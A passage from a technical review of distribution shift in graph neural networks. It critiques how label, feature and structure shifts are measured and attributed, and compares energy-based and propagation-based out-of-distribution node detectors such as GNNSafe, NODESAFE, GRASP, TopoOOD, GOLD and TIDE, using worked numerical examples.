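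Pseudo-labels are a poor substitute for the target graph's missing class labels. If a classifier assigns papers to topic 1 exactly when they contain a certain word, then every paper with that pseudo-label contains the word, in both graphs. Comparing features within pseudo-classes would never reveal a change in how often the word appears in papers that are truly about topic 1. A better check is to weight the source nodes to match the target's estimated class shares, then repeat the two-sample test. If the estimated shares are right, label shift alone can't explain any remaining difference.

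On the Elliptic data, Maganti measured an MMD of 0.20 to 0.31 between the training data and each test step. It changed little even as the illicit share fell from 11.6% to 0.3%. Maganti concludes that P(X|Y), the distribution of features within each class, is approximately stable and that the shift is overwhelmingly in the class proportions.

The flat MMD doesn't support that conclusion. Under pure label shift, the MMD equals the change in the illicit share times the MMD between illicit and legitimate transactions. With a Gaussian kernel, the MMD between the two classes is at most √2, so label shift alone could produce an MMD of no more than 0.113 · 1.41 = 0.16. If Maganti used such a kernel, values of 0.20 and above suggest that P(X|Y) had changed as well, although sampling error may account for part of the excess. The MMD also provides almost no information about illicit transactions late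 in the test period, because at an illicit share of 0.3%, even a complete change in their features would alter it by at most 0.004.

### Estimating conditional shift

Zhu and colleagues estimate conditional shift, which they define as a change in P(Y|X) or in P(Y|H), where H stands for the GNN's representations. Either can change without a change in P(X|Y), because label shift alone can alter P(Y|X), and a change in links alone can alter P(Y|H).

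In their CSBM analysis, conditional shift is the share of target nodes whose most probable class would be different under the source distribution. Their own formulas contradict their claim that this share is an upper limit on the loss of accuracy. If homophily falls from 0.8 to 0.6 in the example above, the GCN's accuracy falls from 99.2% to 78.8%, but the most probable class for any given representation stays the same, so the formula gives a conditional shift of zero.

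For real graphs, the estimate is a Wasserstein distance, the smallest total change needed to turn one distribution into another. The procedure pairs the GNN's predictions on target nodes with the true labels of source nodes. Each pair has a loss of −ln p, where p is the probability that the GNN gives to that label, and the estimate is the lowest average loss over all possible pairings.

Suppose the source has equal numbers of papers on two topics. If the GNN is 90% confident about every target paper and predicts each topic equally often, the estimate is 0.11. If its confidence falls to 70%, the estimate rises to 0.36. If it stays 90% confident but predicts one topic for 70% of papers, the estimate is 0.54, because a fifth of the papers must be paired with the other label. The estimate therefore rises with label shift as well as with lower confidence. It would not rise if the GNN confidently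 gave every paper the wrong topic, since the predictions would still be evenly split.

Even so, Zhu and colleagues found that the estimate tracked a GCN's performance more closely than a common measure of distance between representations, on CSBM graphs and the PubMed citation network. When the PubMed training sample was unrepresentative, using the estimate as a training penalty raised the F1 score from 63.4 to 71.5 out of 100, about half the way to the 79.7 that a random sample gave. This is good evidence that the estimate can signal lost accuracy, but not that it identifies the cause.

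### What counts as a loss

Which shift explains a loss in performance depends partly on how performance is measured. Suppose a fraud detector catches 70% of illicit transactions and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones. If the illicit share falls from 11.6% to 0.3% and these rates stay the same, accuracy rises from 95.6% to 98.9%, but the F1 score falls from 0.79 to 0.28 because most flagged transactions are now legitimate.

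For a classifier that judges each transaction by its own features, pure label shift therefore lowers precision (the share of flagged transactions that are illicit) but leaves recall (the share of illicit transactions it catches) unchanged. Maganti describes the opposite pattern on Elliptic, with lower recall and stable precision, and attributes it to label shift. That pattern is better evidence that the illicit transactions' features or surroundings changed.

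### TSA's error bound

Hsu and colleagues, whose TSA method adapts a trained GNN to new patterns of connection, derive a bound on the change in error with a term for each kind of shift:

|error in source − error in target| ≤ B · (2 · TV + N) + Δ.

- **B** is the source error rate for the class that the GNN classifies worst.
- **TV** is the total variation distance between the two graphs' class proportions, and represents label shift.
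- **N** represents neighbourhood shift. For nodes of each class, it takes the largest relative change in any class's share of their neighbours, then averages over the target nodes.
- **Δ** represents feature shift. It is the change in error rates that remains when a node's class and its neighbours' classes are fixed.

Suppose a GNN misclassifies 10% of papers on each topic, and topic 1 grows from 50% to 70% of papers while the link probabilities stay the same. The label term is 0.1 · 2 · 0.2 = 0.04. The largest relative change among neighbours is 0.52 for papers on topic 1 and 0.84 for those on topic 0, so N is 0.61 and its term is 0.06. If Δ is zero, the error can change by at most 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.10, or 10 percentage points.

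Each term is a worst case, so the terms do not mean that label shift causes 40% of the loss and neighbourhood shift 60%. The actual loss might be zero, for example if the GNN still misclassifies 10% of papers on each topic. The absolute values prevent a harmful change from cancelling a helpful one. The proof also arbitrarily multiplies the change in class proportions by the source error rates. Using the target error rates would be equally valid but give different terms.

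The terms' names can also mislead. In the example, the neighbourhood term is the larger of the two, although P(A|Y) has not changed. Δ is not purely a feature term either, because it doesn't hold the number of neighbours constant. With fewer neighbours, the averages in message passing become noisier, so error rates can rise even if P(X|Y) stays the same.

### Matcha's split between representation and classifier

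Bao and colleagues, who developed Matcha, divide the loss exactly instead of bounding it. They start from the best accuracy that any final classifier could achieve on the target if the GNN's encoder stayed the same:

- **Representation degradation** is the source accuracy minus this best accuracy.
- **Classifier bias** is this best accuracy minus the actual target accuracy.

The two parts add up to the whole loss. Calculating them requires target labels, since we have to find the best classifier for the target.

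Bao and colleagues prove that, for a one-layer GNN on a two-class contextual stochastic block model (CSBM), the cause of the accuracy loss depends on the type of shift. If the average features of both classes move by the same moderate amount, the loss comes entirely from classifier bias, and moving the decision boundary recovers the lost accuracy. If homophily or degree falls while homophily stays above 0.5, the loss comes entirely from representation degradation, because the classes overlap more and no boundary can separate them as well as before.

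Suppose nodes have 10 neighbours and a homophily of 0.8, and each class's average again lies one standard deviation from the midpoint. The GNN adds six times the neighbours' average features to each node's own, the best multiple for this graph, and reaches 98.4% accuracy. If both classes' features shift by 0.3 standard deviations, accuracy falls to 93.9%, but a new classifier would restore it to 98.4%. If homophily falls to 0.6 instead, accuracy drops to 84.7%, and a new classifier would not help.

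Matcha's split shows which part of the model needs repair, but not which shift caused the loss. If the two classes' average features move closer together, to 48% of their original distance, accuracy also falls to 84.7%. This is a pure feature shift, yet the loss is again all representation degradation, just as it is when homophily falls.

### Homophily differences under other names

Tests of shifts over time, between places or in features may also involve a change in homophily. In Facebook-100, a collection of university social networks, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Structural Disparity in Graph Neural Networks*, found an average homophily difference of 0.36 between training and test data. Methods designed for other kinds of shift improved performance there by only 0.12% on average. They suggest that the homophily difference could be the main reason for poor performance,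 but this is a correlation, and the networks also differ in other ways.

Mao and colleagues also tested the effect more directly by training models on nodes with each network's typical pattern of connections and evaluating them on the rest. The table gives accuracy in percent. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a neural network that ignores links.

| | PubMed | arXiv | Squirrel | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
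| GCN, random split | 89.2 | 73.0 | 58.1 | 75.1 |
| GCN, split by homophily | 51.0 | 34.9 | 32.1 | 43.4 |
| MLP, split by homophily | 68.4 | 33.2 | 24.6 | 34.8 |

On PubMed, the MLP beats the GCN by 17 points, which is strong evidence that messages from neighbours make the GCN less accurate. The arXiv result is less clear, because the MLP does no better than the GCN. Papers that mostly cite other fields may use less typical vocabulary, so the split probably changes the features as well.

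Homophily can differ even within one network, depending on which nodes are chosen for labelling. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Alleviating Structural Distribution Shift in Graph Anomaly Detection*, report that in a data set from Amazon, an average of 11.3% of a fraudulent node's neighbours were also fraudulent in the training data, but only 4.3% in the test data. For normal nodes, the share of normal neighbours barely changed, from 97.9% to 97.6%. Because fraud is rare, the average homophily of the whole graph would hide the change. Gao and colleagues attribute the change to annotators finding fraud more easily when it is surrounded by other fraud. This is plausible, but their further analysis does not test it, because they build the same assumption into how they split the data.

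Recovering accuracy by repairing the graph is weaker evidence of which shift caused the loss. Jiang, Qiu and Huang (2025), in *Does Homophily Help in Robust Test-time Node Classification?*, removed links between classes from an arXiv test graph of later papers, and a GNN with fixed weights became more accurate. On Chameleon, where most links join different classes, removing links within classes helped even though the shift was in the features. Their theorems imply that such changes help a fixed classifier whether or not homophily has shifted.

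Maganti's experiment with shuffled links has a similar limitation. Replacing the real Elliptic links with random ones raised GraphSAGE's F1 score from 0.290 to 0.380, and removing all links raised it to 0.316, so the real links hurt that model. However, 0.290 is close to GraphSAGE's score when the test period was visible during training, and far below its 0.689 in the inductive setting. The finding may therefore not apply to the better model trained inductively.

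### Why the order of changes matters

If the feature shift and the fall in homophily from the Matcha example happen together, accuracy falls from 98.4% to 74.8%. This loss of 23.6 points is more than the sum of the separate losses, because a shifted boundary causes more errors when the classes lie closer together.

| Order of changes | Loss from features | Loss from homophily |
|---|---|---|
| Features first | 4.5 | 19.1 |
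| Homophily first | 9.9 | 13.7 |
| Average of both orders | 7.2 | 16.4 |

Both orders account for the whole loss, and the data don't favour either. Matcha attributes 13.7 points to representation degradation and 9.9 to classifier bias, which is the same split that results from changing homophily first.

The last row gives the Shapley values, which come from a game theory method for dividing a total among contributors. Each contributor's share is the average of what it adds over all possible orders of adding the contributors. This division meets a formal definition of fairness, but it doesn't predict how much a repair would recover. Undoing the feature shift alone would recover 9.9 points, and undoing the fall in homophily alone would recover 19.1.

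### Shapley values for distribution shifts

*Why did the distribution change?* (2021) uses Shapley values to attribute a change in a distribution to the causal mechanisms behind it. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, extend the idea to a model's performance:

1. Use a known causal graph to split the joint distribution into separate components.
2. For every set of components, estimate the model's performance if only that set had changed. The method does this by weighting source data, using classifiers trained to tell source from target.
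3. Average each component's effect over all orders.

The causal graph is essential, as one of their examples shows. Suppose a linear model predicts Y from X. In one case Y causes X and the average of Y changes, while in the other X causes Y and the average of X changes. The model's loss rises by the same amount in both, but the rise should be attributed to Y in the first case and to X in the second. Observational data generally isn't enough to tell which case applies. *ShapShift* (2026), which attributes changes in a model's predictions, notes that earlier methods rely on expert knowledge or on assumptions about causality or the form of the shift, or else give only a coarse breakdown.

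No published method appears to use Shapley values to divide a GNN's loss among feature, label and structure shift. Among the closest work, *LLM Features Can Hurt GNNs* (2026) calculates Shapley values for a model's inputs, including its links, its original features and features from a language model, but not for changes between a source and a target. Adding the language model's features to the original ones lowered an MLP's accuracy on PubMed by 17 points. The Shapley values substantially understate this drop because they are averages. *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* (2026) monitors explanations of a GNN's predictions for early signs of failure on changing graphs. It describes earlier work on shifts in explanations as entirely about tabular data.

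With a CSBM, a Shapley attribution would be straightforward. The three components P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(A|Y) give eight combinations of source and target, and we could generate graphs for each and measure the GNN's accuracy. Attribution is harder on real graphs, even with target labels, because the weighting that Zhang and colleagues use can make some nodes count more but can't give a node the neighbours it would have had under the target's P(A|Y). That would require rewiring the source graph, using a model of how its links form.

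The result would also depend on the choice of components. When a topic grows, any errors caused by the new mix of neighbours would count as label shift if the components are P(Y) and P(A|Y), but as neighbourhood shift if that mix is a separate component, as in TSA's bound.

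## How do detectors use a classifier's outputs and a node's neighbours?

The simplest detectors need no training beyond that of the GNN. They turn the GNN's logits for a node into a single score.

### Softmax probability and energy

One such score, as described earlier, is one minus the maximum softmax probability (MSP). The energy score of a node with logits z₁ to z_C is

E = −ln(e^z₁ + … + e^z_C).

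| Logits | Softmax probabilities | 1 − MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.33 | −2.41 |
| 5, 4, 3 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.33 | −5.41 |
| 6, 6, 0 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.00 | 0.50 | −6.69 |
| 1, 1, −5 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.00 | 0.50 | −1.69 |

Every logit in the second row is 3 higher than in the first. This multiplies every exponential by e³, which cancels in the softmax, so the probabilities stay the same, but the energy falls by 3. The last two rows show why this difference can be useful. If we read logits as evidence, the third paper fits two topics well and the fourth fits both poorly. The two papers have the same MSP, but the fourth has higher energy, which marks it as less familiar.

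The weakness is that training doesn't fix the constant. The usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct class, so adding a constant to a node's logits leaves the loss unchanged. Wu and colleagues argue that training nevertheless tends to lower the energy of ID nodes. For a small training step that changes only one node's logits, this is true if p is larger than the sum of the squared class probabilities. This condition holds when the correct class already has by far the highest probability, but not when the GNN is confidently wrong. The argument also doesn't cover OOD nodes, which go through the same weights, so training can lower their energy too.

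A feature or structure shift can affect either score only by changing the logits. If random links give a paper neighbours from several topics, message passing mixes their words, the logits become less decisive and the energy usually rises. But if authors cite their own topic more, the mixed words become more specific to that topic and the energy may fall, making the shifted papers appear more in-distribution than the originals. A feature shift that makes topic-specific words more common can have the same effect. Wang, Qiu and Huang, whose TIDE detector separates feature information from link information, add that a GNN relying mainly on links can still make confident predictions when only the features have shifted.

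Pure label shift does not move these scores in a consistent direction because the effect depends on which topic grows, as in the earlier example with the word "protein". If the topic with the lower average energy grows, the target graph looks more familiar than the source.

### GNNSafe: averaging energy over neighbours

GNNSafe, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the starting point for most later work on energy scores for nodes. It computes each node's energy and then repeatedly mixes it with the neighbours' energies:

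new energy = α · (own energy) + (1 − α) · (average energy of neighbours).

The default is two rounds with α = 0.5. With a two-layer GNN, a node's final score can therefore depend on nodes up to four links away.

Suppose ID nodes have an energy of −5 and OOD nodes −1. An OOD node with three OOD neighbours and one ID neighbour has a neighbour average of −2, so its score after one round is 0.5 · (−1) + 0.5 · (−2) = −1.5. An OOD node with only ID neighbours scores 0.5 · (−1) + 0.5 · (−5) = −3. An ID node with only OOD neighbours also scores −3, so a detector can't distinguish these last two nodes by score.

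Wu and colleagues describe propagation as amplifying the gap between ID and OOD nodes. In this example it can't, because averaging leaves the gap at 4 at best. The benefit comes from reducing the variation within each group. Suppose individual energies vary independently around −5 and −1 with a standard deviation of 4, which gives an AUROC of 76% before propagation. If every node has four neighbours, one round has these effects:

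| OOD neighbours of each OOD node | OOD neighbours of each ID node | Gap between averages | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 90% |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 74% |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 62% |
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 50% |

Propagation helps in the first two rows and hurts in the others. Real networks probably benefit less, because message passing has already made neighbours' energies similar, so their errors no longer average out as well. When Wu and colleagues varied the number of propagation rounds from 1 to 64, AUROC first rose and then fell as the scores became too similar.

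Propagation lets a shift affect a node's score through its neighbours' energies as well as its own. This makes a group of linked OOD nodes easier to detect, but a single OOD node surrounded by ID nodes harder to detect. An ID node next to an OOD group may cause a false alarm.

GNNSafe++ is an optional way to train GNNSafe when some OOD examples are available. It adds a penalty when an ID node's energy is above one limit or an outlier's energy is below another. With limits of −5 and −1, an energy of −3 gives a penalty of 2² = 4 for either an ID node or an outlier. Wu and colleagues prove that the best classifier can satisfy both limits, because adding a constant to all of a node's logits changes its energy but not its predicted probabilities.

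### How GNNSafe performed on each shift

Real networks seldom come with labelled OOD nodes, so Wu and colleagues created three kinds of OOD data for Cora, an Amazon co-purchase network and a co-author network:

- **Regenerated edges:** a stochastic block model generates new links, and the original graph is ID.
- **Interpolated features:** random mixtures of existing feature vectors replace the nodes' features.
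- **Held-out classes:** some classes are absent from training, and their nodes are OOD.

They also ran the Twitch and arXiv tests described earlier. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| OOD nodes | MSP | Energy | GNNSafe | GNNSafe++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, regenerated edges | 70.9 | 71.7 | 87.5 | 90.6 |
| Cora, interpolated features | 85.4 | 86.2 | 93.4 | 95.6 |
| Cora, held-out classes | 91.4 | 91.4 | 92.8 | 92.8 |
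| Amazon, regenerated edges | 98.3 | 98.5 | 99.6 | 99.8 |
| Amazon, interpolated features | 97.3 | 97.9 | 98.6 | 99.6 |
| Amazon, held-out classes | 94.0 | 93.8 | 97.4 | 97.5 |
| Twitch, other regions | 33.6 | 51.2 | 66.8 | 95.4 |
| arXiv, later papers | 63.9 | 64.2 | 71.1 | 74.8 |

On Cora, propagation adds 16 points for regenerated edges, 7 for interpolated features and only 1 for held-out classes. These gains don't show that propagation is best suited to structure shift, because the tests also differ in how ID and OOD nodes are connected. In the first two tests, the OOD nodes are in a separate graph, so ID and OOD nodes are never neighbours, which is the most favourable case in the previous table. Held-out classes are in the same network as the known ones, where links between ID and OOD nodes weaken the effect. Scores on Amazon were already too high to show much about this difference.

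The same kind of shift can also be much easier to detect in one network than in another. Before propagation, energy detects regenerated edges with an AUROC of 72% on Cora and 98.5% on Amazon. This may be because Amazon has about 31 edges per node and Cora only two, so random links could change an Amazon product's neighbourhood more consistently.

On Twitch, the MSP result of 33.6% means that the GNN was usually more confident about users from other regions than about users from its own. GNNSafe++ did far better, but its training outliers came from yet another Twitch region. Its arXiv outliers were papers from 2015 and 2016, just before the test period. These results therefore apply to cases where examples of a similar shift are already available. Even with the arXiv outliers, GNNSafe++ improved on GNNSafe by less than four points.

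### NODESAFE: keeping energies comparable

Because the constant in the logits is free, two ID nodes with the same predicted probabilities can have energies of −2.41 and −5.41, as in the first table. Propagation then spreads these arbitrary differences to their neighbours. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs*, propose NODESAFE, which adds two penalties to GNNSafe's training:

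- **The norm penalty** is the variance of the logit vectors' lengths, divided by their average length.
- **The sum penalty** is the variance of the sums of the logits, divided by their average sum.

Two nodes with logits (2, 1, 0) and (5, 4, 3) have logit vectors of length 2.24 and 7.07, which give a norm penalty of 1.26. Their logits sum to 3 and 12, which gives a sum penalty of 2.7. Both penalties would be zero if the nodes had identical logits. The published formula for the sum penalty is flawed because a negative average sum makes it reward variation. The default weight of this term is only 0.001, which limits the flaw's effect.

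Fixing the length of the logit vector bounds the energy, but less tightly than the paper claims. For seven classes and a length of 10, the paper's formula gives a range of −5.7 to 1.8. A confident prediction with one logit of 10 and six of 0 has an energy of −10, well below that range. The derivation takes the lower bound from the point where all the logits are equal, but the energy isn't lowest there.

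NODESAFE reduced the share of OOD nodes that a detector accepts when it is set to accept 95% of ID nodes. On three citation networks with artificial shifts, the average reduction was 28 percentage points for regenerated edges, 18 for interpolated features and 7 for held-out classes. On later arXiv papers, the reduction was under 3 points, and the detector still accepted 84% of them. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because the energies of older and newer papers are too similar and the GNN classifies the older ones too poorly.

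On Twitch, the average AUROC rose from 66.8% to 90.0%, but the average hides a reversal:

| AUROC in percent | Spanish network | French network | Russian network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 38.8 | 57.2 | 57.7 |
| GNNSafe | 49.1 | 63.5 | 87.9 |
| NODESAFE | 94.4 | 96.1 | 79.4 |

For the Russian network, the share of OOD users accepted at the 95% threshold rose from 44% to 90%. More comparable energies therefore do not guarantee better detection for every population.

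The experiments support limiting the length of the logits, but cast doubt on the idea that free constants alone were GNNSafe's main problem. With only the norm penalty, which limits their length, average AUROC on Cora was 92.6%, slightly above GNNSafe's 91.3%. With only the sum penalty, which directly targets the free constant, it fell to 69.3%. Yang and colleagues say the sum penalty needs the norm penalty to be effective.

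NODESAFE adds no new information about features or links, so a shift must still change the logits of a node or its neighbours to be detected. NODESAFE will miss an OOD node whose logits are typical of a known class.

### GRASP: when does propagation help?

Ma, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Score Propagation in Graph Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derive a condition for propagation to preserve or improve the separation between ID and OOD nodes. Suppose there are N test nodes of each kind, and two nodes share a link with probability p if they are of the same kind and q if they are not. The condition is p − q > 1/N.

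Replacing each node's score with the sum of its neighbours' scores shows where the condition comes from. On average, a node has Np neighbours on its own side and Nq on the other, so the expected gap between the average ID and OOD scores is N(p − q) times the original gap. The gap grows if Np exceeds Nq by more than 1. With N = 1,000, p = 0.006 and q = 0.002, the averages are six and two, so the gap becomes four times as large.

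The theorem covers only average scores, not the variation around them, so a larger gap between the averages need not mean a higher AUROC. It also requires the original score to be right on average. If OOD nodes initially look more familiar than ID nodes, propagation can magnify the mistake.

Class homophily matters only through its effect on p and q. Suppose papers on each of two known topics cite only papers on the other, and papers on an unseen topic cite only each other. Homophily is low, but propagation works well because no links join ID and OOD papers. Now suppose a network has 5,000 links, and 20 papers on an unseen topic each have ten links, all to papers on known topics. If all the other links join papers on the same topic, 96% of links are within a class, so homophily is very high, but every OOD paper has only ID neighbours. Cai and colleagues likewise consider class similarity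 a poor guide to how much mixing a detector should allow.

When the OOD nodes belong to unseen classes, however, networks with low homophily often have many links between ID and OOD nodes. Ma and colleagues, who developed GRASP, tested this case on ten networks. The table gives AUROC in percent for six of them.

| | Cora | Chameleon | Squirrel | Reddit2 | arXiv-year | Snap-patents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
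| MSP | 84.6 | 58.0 | 48.5 | 46.6 | 47.2 | 47.0 |
| Energy | 85.5 | 59.2 | 45.1 | 44.1 | 51.4 | 46.0 |
| GNNSafe | 87.5 | 50.4 | 35.9 | 32.0 | 35.3 | 27.4 |
| GRASP | 93.5 | 76.9 | 61.1 | 98.5 | 81.2 | 72.1 |

GNNSafe did worse than plain energy on four of the five networks that the paper classes as having low homophily: Chameleon, Squirrel, arXiv-year and Snap-patents. On the fifth, Wiki, GNNSafe reached 60.3% and energy 29.0%. GNNSafe also did worse on Reddit2, which has high homophily. Plain energy was below 50% there, so one possible reason is the second limitation, that propagation reinforces a score that ranks nodes in the wrong order.

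GRASP adds links to the graph before propagating, in four steps:

1. Treat the test nodes with the highest MSP as probably ID and those with the lowest as probably OOD.
2. Give each training node the ratio (links to probable ID nodes) / (links to probable OOD nodes + 1).
3. Link the half of the training nodes with the highest ratios to each other.
4. Propagate the MSP scores over the enlarged graph for eight rounds.

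A training node with six links to probable ID nodes and one to a probable OOD node has a ratio of 6/(1 + 1) = 3. A node with two links to probable ID nodes and three to probable OOD nodes has a ratio of 2/(3 + 1) = 0.5. The new links join nodes that are certain to be ID into a large block, and the block's scores spread to the test nodes attached to it. Ma and colleagues prove that two rounds of spreading widen the average gap between ID and OOD scores if the block has more links to ID test nodes than to OOD ones.

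On the five smaller networks, GRASP's selection rule accounted for less than half of its improvement over MSP. Average AUROC was 75% for MSP, 81% when GRASP linked a random half of the training nodes and 85% when it linked the best half. Adding links directly among the probable ID and probable OOD test nodes gave only 66%, because those links reinforced mistakes in the initial guesses.

GRASP's score can respond to a shift that lowers the GNN's confidence or changes how closely test nodes connect to the training data. Connectivity helps it detect an unseen class that has few links to known nodes. Connectivity doesn't help when papers on a new topic cite the established literature as often as other papers do, or when a few scattered nodes change their features but keep their links. The ID neighbours of those scattered nodes then pull their scores back towards normal.

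### TopoOOD: variation within a neighbourhood

An OOD node with only ID neighbours may still stand out because its logits differ from theirs. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Out-of-Distribution Detection Goes Neighborhood Shaping*, use this difference in their detector, TopoOOD. Its basic score adds up the differences across all links in a node's neighbourhood:

V = Σ ‖ z_i / √(1 + d_i) − z_j / √(1 + d_j) ‖².

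Here z_i is the logit vector of node i, and d_i is its number of links. This quantity is a local form of Dirichlet energy, a measure of how smoothly values vary over a graph. Despite the name, it is unrelated to the energy score.

Suppose there are two known topics, each node has three links, and the central node's neighbours don't link to each other.

| Central node | Its three neighbours | V |
|---|---|---|
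| ID, logits (4, 0) | Same topic, (4, 0) | 0 |
| OOD, logits (1, 1) | ID, (4, 0) | 7.5 |
| OOD, logits (1, 1) | OOD, (1, 1) | 0 |
| ID, logits (4, 0) | The other known topic, (0, 4) | 24 |

In the second row, TopoOOD detects the isolated OOD node that propagation tends to hide. The third row shows the reverse case, a uniform group of OOD nodes that GNNSafe would detect but V would not. The last row would be a false alarm, because disagreement between two known topics raises the score even more than novelty does.

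V also depends directly on the links through d_i. If a paper has 99 links, each of its neighbours has three, and the paper and its neighbours all have logits (4, 0), then V is 99 · (0.4 − 2)² = 253. A structure shift that only changes the number of links can therefore change V without affecting any logits, but highly cited ID papers can also have a high V.

Bao, Wu and colleagues prove that V is lower on average for ID nodes under four assumptions. Neighbourhoods of ID and OOD nodes must be of similar size, and ID nodes must be more common around other ID nodes. Logits must be equally large on average in both groups, and ID logits must be more alike than OOD ones. Because the proof assumes equally large logits, TopoOOD is a useful complement to energy, which works best when ID nodes have larger logits.

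Larger neighbourhoods contain more evidence but overlap more. In a connected graph, they eventually grow to cover the whole graph, so every node gets the same V. TopoOOD therefore calculates V from immediate neighbours and spreads it with GNNSafe's averaging rule. This gives nearby nodes more influence than distant ones, but many links between ID and OOD nodes can again make their scores similar.

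The paper also introduces tests that split a network by its local structure. One uses the share of a node's neighbour pairs that are linked to each other. A node with four neighbours has six pairs of neighbours, so if three of those pairs are linked, the share is 0.5. The test treats nodes with high shares as ID and those with low shares as OOD. Across its tests, the paper reports AUROC up to about 15% higher than earlier methods. The structural splits may also include feature and label shifts, because products or authors in tightly connected groups may differ from others in their features and classes.

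### GOLD: training on synthetic outliers

GNNSafe++ works well if its training outliers resemble the OOD nodes it later meets, but users often have no such examples. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *GOLD*, generate outliers from ID data alone by alternating between two steps:

1. Keep the GNN fixed and train a generative model to imitate its representations of ID nodes.
2. Keep the generator fixed and train the GNN to classify ID nodes correctly while giving them lower energies than the synthetic representations.

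At first, the synthetic representations look like ID nodes. The second step moves the real ID nodes away from them, so the synthetic ones become outliers. Repeating the first step produces new examples close to the updated ID nodes, so the task doesn't become too easy.

GOLD also passes each energy through a small neural network that learns to distinguish ID nodes from synthetic ones. This network can't add information about the node, since energy is its only input. If its output always rises with energy, the ranking of nodes and the AUROC stay the same. Most of any improvement in ranking must then come from retraining the GNN.

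GOLD's generator produces representations that already combine features and links. A feature shift, a structure shift or an unseen class can each affect the score if it moves a node into a region that the synthetic outliers covered. But GOLD can't target just one of these shifts, and it will miss any shift that leaves representations close to those of ID nodes. Real OOD nodes may also lie in a different direction from the synthetic ones.

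The results suggest that synthetic outliers can be very effective. In its best case, GOLD reduced the share of OOD nodes accepted at the 95% threshold from 33.6% to 1.8%. The 33.6% figure matches the Twitch result for GNNSafe++, which trained on real outliers.

### Where these methods stand

Newer detectors build on the same ideas. *Graph OOD Detection via Plug-and-Play Energy-based Evaluation and Propagation* includes propagation in training so that the GNN can adjust to it, whereas GNNSafe applies it after training. *Harnessing Feature Resonance under Arbitrary Target Alignment for Out-of-Distribution Node Detection* (2025) combines synthetic outliers with a method for selecting test nodes that are probably OOD. It reports that the combination lowers FPR95 by an average of 18.5% compared with earlier methods, while the selection method alone lowers it by 10.9%.

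In 2026, Wang, Qiu and Huang reported improvements of up to 34% in FPR95 for TIDE. Their review of graph-specific methods still centres on GNNSafe, NODESAFE, GOLD and DeGEM, the last of which is an energy-based method for networks with low homophily. Cai and colleagues warn that differences between published results can depend as much on the available data and the choice of test as on the method.

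The Twitch test now leaves little room for improvement. NODESAFE accepts only 3.4% of OOD users when trained on real outliers, close to the 1.8% that GOLD accepts without training on any. On arXiv, NODESAFE still accepts 75% of later papers when trained on real outliers from 2015 and 2016. Papers from 2018 are the hardest, with an AUROC of 71%, compared with 82% for those from 2020.

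## Can a detector treat features and connections separately?

The detectors described so far compute a score after message passing has mixed each node's features with its links. Another approach processes features and links in separate networks, so that the detector can distinguish a change in one from a change in the other. Among detectors for single nodes, TIDE (Wang et al., ICML 2026) is the clearest attempt to do this.

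### TIDE's three networks

TIDE trains three networks side by side, and each learns to predict a node's class:

- **The joint encoder** is a GCN that receives both features and links. It produces the representation Z.
- **The feature network** receives only the node's own features. It produces V.
- **The structure network** is a GCN that receives only the links, with every node's feature set to 1. It produces Q.

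Wang and colleagues argue that patterns in features alone or links alone are often spurious, meaning they predict the class in the training data but not after a shift. V and Q are meant to absorb these patterns so that Z can specialise in patterns that involve both features and links.

All three networks train with an information bottleneck. It relies on mutual information, written I(Z;Y), which is the amount by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about Y. Learning the result of a fair coin toss is worth one bit. For the joint encoder, the bottleneck maximises

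I(Z;Y) − β · I(X,A;Z).

The first term rewards Z for predicting the class, and the second penalises it for any information it keeps about the input. In practice, the encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each number in a node's representation, then draws the number at random from a bell curve with those values. The penalty grows as this curve moves away from a standard bell curve. If the standard deviation is 1, the penalty is 0 for a mean of 0, 2β for a mean of 2 and 8β for a mean of 4.

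TIDE adds two regularisers. One penalises I(A;X|Z), the dependence between features and links that remains once we know Z. The other penalises information that any two of the three representations share.

The code replaces the first regulariser with a simpler task, in which another network reconstructs X from Z. If Z determines X completely, no dependence between X and A can remain given Z. But this task also rewards keeping words in Z that are unrelated to a paper's topic, which the bottleneck penalises.

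After training, TIDE discards the feature and structure networks. It computes the energy score from the joint encoder's logits and averages it over neighbours, as GNNSafe does. Each node therefore gets a single score, and a high score doesn't show whether the node's features, its links or both have changed.

### Does the information add up?

TIDE's design is based on the equation

I(X,A;Y) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Y|Z) + I(A;Y|Z).

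It divides the available information about the class into a joint part, a feature part and a structure part. The chain rule of information theory gives almost the same sum, but its last term is I(A;Y|Z,X), the information that the links add once we know both Z and the features. The two versions of this term are related by

I(A;Y|Z,X) = I(A;Y|Z) + I(A;X|Z,Y) − I(A;X|Z).

Wang and colleagues require features and links to be independent given Z, but this removes only the last term. The three-part sum is correct only if features and links are also independent given both Z and the class.

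Suppose half of a bank's accounts belong to businesses, half of all accounts have many payment partners, and the two properties are independent. The bank labels an account suspicious if it is a personal account with many partners or a business account with few. This label is the "exclusive or" of the two properties, so neither property alone provides any information about it, but together they determine it.

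The table compares this case with an ordinary one. In the ordinary case, two topics are equally common, and features and links each indicate the right topic 80% of the time, with independent errors. All figures are in bits.

| Case | Representation Z | True information | Three-part sum | I(A;X given Z) | I(A;X given Z and Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious accounts | Empty | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
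| Suspicious accounts | The label only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Suspicious accounts | Both properties | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two imperfect signs of a topic | Empty | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0 |

In the first row, features and links are independent given Z, as TIDE requires, but the sum misses all the information. In the last row, the sum is too high because it double-counts what the two signs have in common.

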